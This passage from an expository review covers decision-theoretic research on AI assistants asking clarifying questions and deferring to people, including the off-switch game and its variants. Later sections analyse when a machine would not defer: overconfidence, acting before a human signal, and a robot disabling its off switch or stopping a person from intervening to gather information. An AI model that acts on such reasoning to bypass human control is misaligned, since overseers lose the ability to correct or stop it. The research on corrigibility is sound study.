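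The method could easily produce such errors because the model estimates the probabilities afresh after each imagined answer instead of applying Bayes' rule, and nothing ensures that the new estimates average out to the old ones. Suppose a model gives even odds that a laptop buyer is an editor, then simulates asking her whether she likes tea. If it estimates an 80% chance that she is an editor whether she says yes or no, the program will calculate an EVOI of 0.81 − 0.55 = 0.26 for a worthless question. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. They also assumed that every question burdens the user equally, although a tenth question may well be more annoying than the first.

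### Who benefits from a question

An average can hide large differences between users. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model in which each user has n yes-or-no preferences. Users in one group start with no for every preference and users in the other start with yes, then each preference flips with probability p. The assistant can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest, and each question carries the same penalty as one wrong guess.

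Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally large and p is 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets five right on average. If it asks about one and assumes that the others match, each guess is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its expected score is 1 + 9 × 0.82 − 1 = 7.38 after subtracting 1 for the question. A second question would lower this to 6.56. If p is 0.4, one answer is such weak evidence about the other preferences that the assistant should ask nothing.

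Now suppose p is 0.1 again but 90% of users belong to the first group. The best policy is to ask nothing and treat everyone as a member of the majority. Its expected utility is 8.2, but majority users get 9 on average and minority users get 1. No single question is worth asking, because even an answer untypical of the majority raises the probability that the user belongs to the minority to only 50%.

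Park and colleagues therefore also consider measures of welfare that give more weight to users who do badly. They tested these on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with the assistant trying to work out which two each person liked best. Each question reduced utility by the value of 0.3 of a correct guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. Giving much more weight to users who did badly raised the best number to nine, and giving them still more weight raised it to all ten. In their theoretical model, by contrast, the best number can eventually fall again as this weight increases. Questions in that model subtract as much utility as they could add, so asking all of them leaves every user with a utility of zero.

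The sushi data also show the danger of looking only one question ahead. Average utility did not rise above its starting level until the third question, so an assistant that asked a question only if its immediate benefit outweighed the burden of asking it would have asked none.

### Rewarding information instead

Another approach is to train an assistant to ask questions that reveal what the user wants, without calculating what the information is worth. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a larger one that carried out customer-service tasks. They rewarded each question by the increase in the log-probability that the small model gave to a written statement of the user's true goal, divided by the statement's length. The reward for asking nothing was zero.

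They trained it on retail tasks and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. The average success rate across five models that did the work rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success was highest at an intermediate limit. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the model doing the work.

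Like entropy, this reward doesn't depend on whether an answer would change the decision. That may matter little in customer service, where most details of a user's goal affect what the assistant should do. The method also needs the true goal during training. Simulated users can supply it, but real users often can't state their goals so completely.

Sometimes there is no decision from which to calculate EVOI. For example, a journalist or an oral historian may interview someone without knowing how she will use the answers. De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that entropy cannot replace EVOI, because a recruiter could gain as many bits by asking whether a job candidate prefers coffee to tea as by asking whether he would relocate. The recruiter also can't list everything worth asking in advance, since the candidate might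 mention something unexpected, such as having worked at NASA.

If an interviewer delegates this judgment to a language model, the result depends heavily on which model she uses. De Lima and Yang gave 11 models the same 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 purposes. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60. Three models gave a probability close to one that an argument about multi-party government was worth pursuing for a debate on collectivism, while three others gave a probability of about zero. An interviewer with even a rough decision in mind can at least check a model's choice of questions against it.

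### Leaving the choice to the person

An assistant can also prepare a plan and let the person decide whether to go ahead. Suppose it could move a passenger to an earlier flight. She would welcome the change with probability 0.6 (utility 1) and dislike it otherwise (utility −1), and leaving the booking alone has utility 0. If the assistant makes the change, the expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets her decide and she knows what she wants, she accepts the change only when it is good for her, so the expected utility is 0.6.

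This is the inequality for recommendation sets again, applied to a set that contains the plan and the option of doing nothing:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where U is the plan's utility to her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use it to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. In their game, a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off. They prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if she chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good for her and might be bad. They call this exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

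People make mistakes, however. If the passenger chooses wrongly with probability e, letting her decide has an expected utility of

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Deferring to her is better than making the change without her only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability q, deferring is better than acting when e is below 1 − q. When the stakes are equal, the assistant should defer if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

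Unequal stakes change this. Suppose the plan has a 0.95 probability of being good, and she gains 1 unit of utility if it is good but loses 10 if it is bad. Acting then has an expected utility of 0.45. Deferring has an expected utility of 0.95 − 1.45e, where e is the probability that she misjudges the plan, so the assistant should defer even if she makes mistakes a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the right action is clear and the child is a poor judge of it.

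They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action proceed. Waiting then gains this much over the better of acting and switching off:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is when she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice depends on what is good for her. If she decided at random, π′ would be zero and waiting could never help. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

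Asking the passenger what she would prefer differs from leaving her the choice, because the assistant can still overrule her answer. When e is 0.1 this makes no difference, because the assistant would follow her answer anyway and expect 0.5. When e is 0.45, a no lowers the probability that the plan is good only to 0.55, so an assistant that asked would go ahead regardless. It would expect 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it had left her the choice. By its own calculation, the assistant does at least as well by keeping the final say. The case for giving it up depends on whether that calculation can be trusted.

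### Deference without uncertainty

The main objection to this argument is that deference lasts only as long as the uncertainty. If μ is 0.2 and the person never errs, waiting gains 0.31 when σ is 1 but less than 0.001 when σ is 0.1. Once the robot is certain, any chance of human error is a reason not to wait, because waiting gives an average of the two outcomes and the robot already knows which one is better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves this for a person whose judgment is noisy.

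This is harmless if the robot is right. But suppose the flight assistant is 95% sure that its plan is good when it should be only 60% sure, and the passenger chooses wrongly one time in ten. The assistant will make the change without her, for an expected utility of 0.2, when leaving the choice to her would give 0.5. Its belief may also leave out what she cares about, in which case more data may not help.

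Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also calculate that exaggerating the uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

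Designers could instead require the assistant to defer however confident it is. This rule lowers expected utility from 0.90 to 0.85 if the assistant's 95% confidence is justified, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 if the right figure is 60%. The rule is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the right figure is 60% is more than one in seven. An assistant that already allowed for that chance would be less confident and would not need the rule, so the rule is useful mainly against errors that the assistant fails to consider.

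Two recent proposals also try to make deference depend less on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a machine that chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is a special case of this game, but here the machine learns to defer through the rewards it receives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another, however much is at stake in the second. A machine with such utilities could obey the command even when it was sure that finishing the task would be better. Both proposals leave designers with the difficulty of choosing the right rewards or ranking.

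### When the machine may not want to learn

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

The first can happen if the machine does not maximise expected utility. Suppose it follows Γ-maximin, which judges an option by its lowest expected utility over a range of beliefs. A plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −0.5, so acting has an expected utility of 0.25. The person will show a green or red light, but the machine does not know which colour means "go". After seeing either light, its probability that the plan is good would range from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility of acting would then be −0.5, so it would stop. Because it can foresee this, it prefers to act before she shows the light. An expected utility maximiser that thought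 the two meanings equally likely would not lose any expected utility by waiting to see the light.

The second reason applies to ordinary Bayesian machines too. If the robot has the wrong model of how a person's choices relate to her preferences, it can expect to learn from her and still draw the wrong conclusion. It may also expect better information from another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the person at the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. For example, a test with a 5% error rate would let the flight assistant expect 0.55, compared with 0.5 from a passenger who errs 10% of the time. If she might cancel the plan before the test finished, the assistant would have a reason to stop her from intervening.

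*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational person. It also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that a machine which infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. A supporter of deference can accept this result, since it assumes that the machine has a good model of her, and the off switch is most valuable when the machine lacks one.

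### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may do better by sometimes acting alone, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has some code that works on just one of the versions, with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

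| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code has an expected utility of −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it has an expected utility of 2. The overall expected utility is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, because the worst result is only −1, and waiting when it has code for version 2.0.

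The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. It could then always defer, and she would run the code only when it matched her computer, for an expected utility of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But if it can send only a limited message, communication sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can have the same effect, because the best policy for each depends on what the other will do. Adding a short explanation to an approval request therefore may not make deference more worthwhile.

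Garber and colleagues also assume that taking up the person's attention doesn't reduce utility, and they cite Freedman and Gleave, who show that the main results of the original game need this assumption. If interrupting the passenger reduces utility by c, letting her decide about the earlier flight has an expected utility of 0.6 − e − c. With an error rate of 0.1, the assistant should leave the choice to her only if c is below 0.3.
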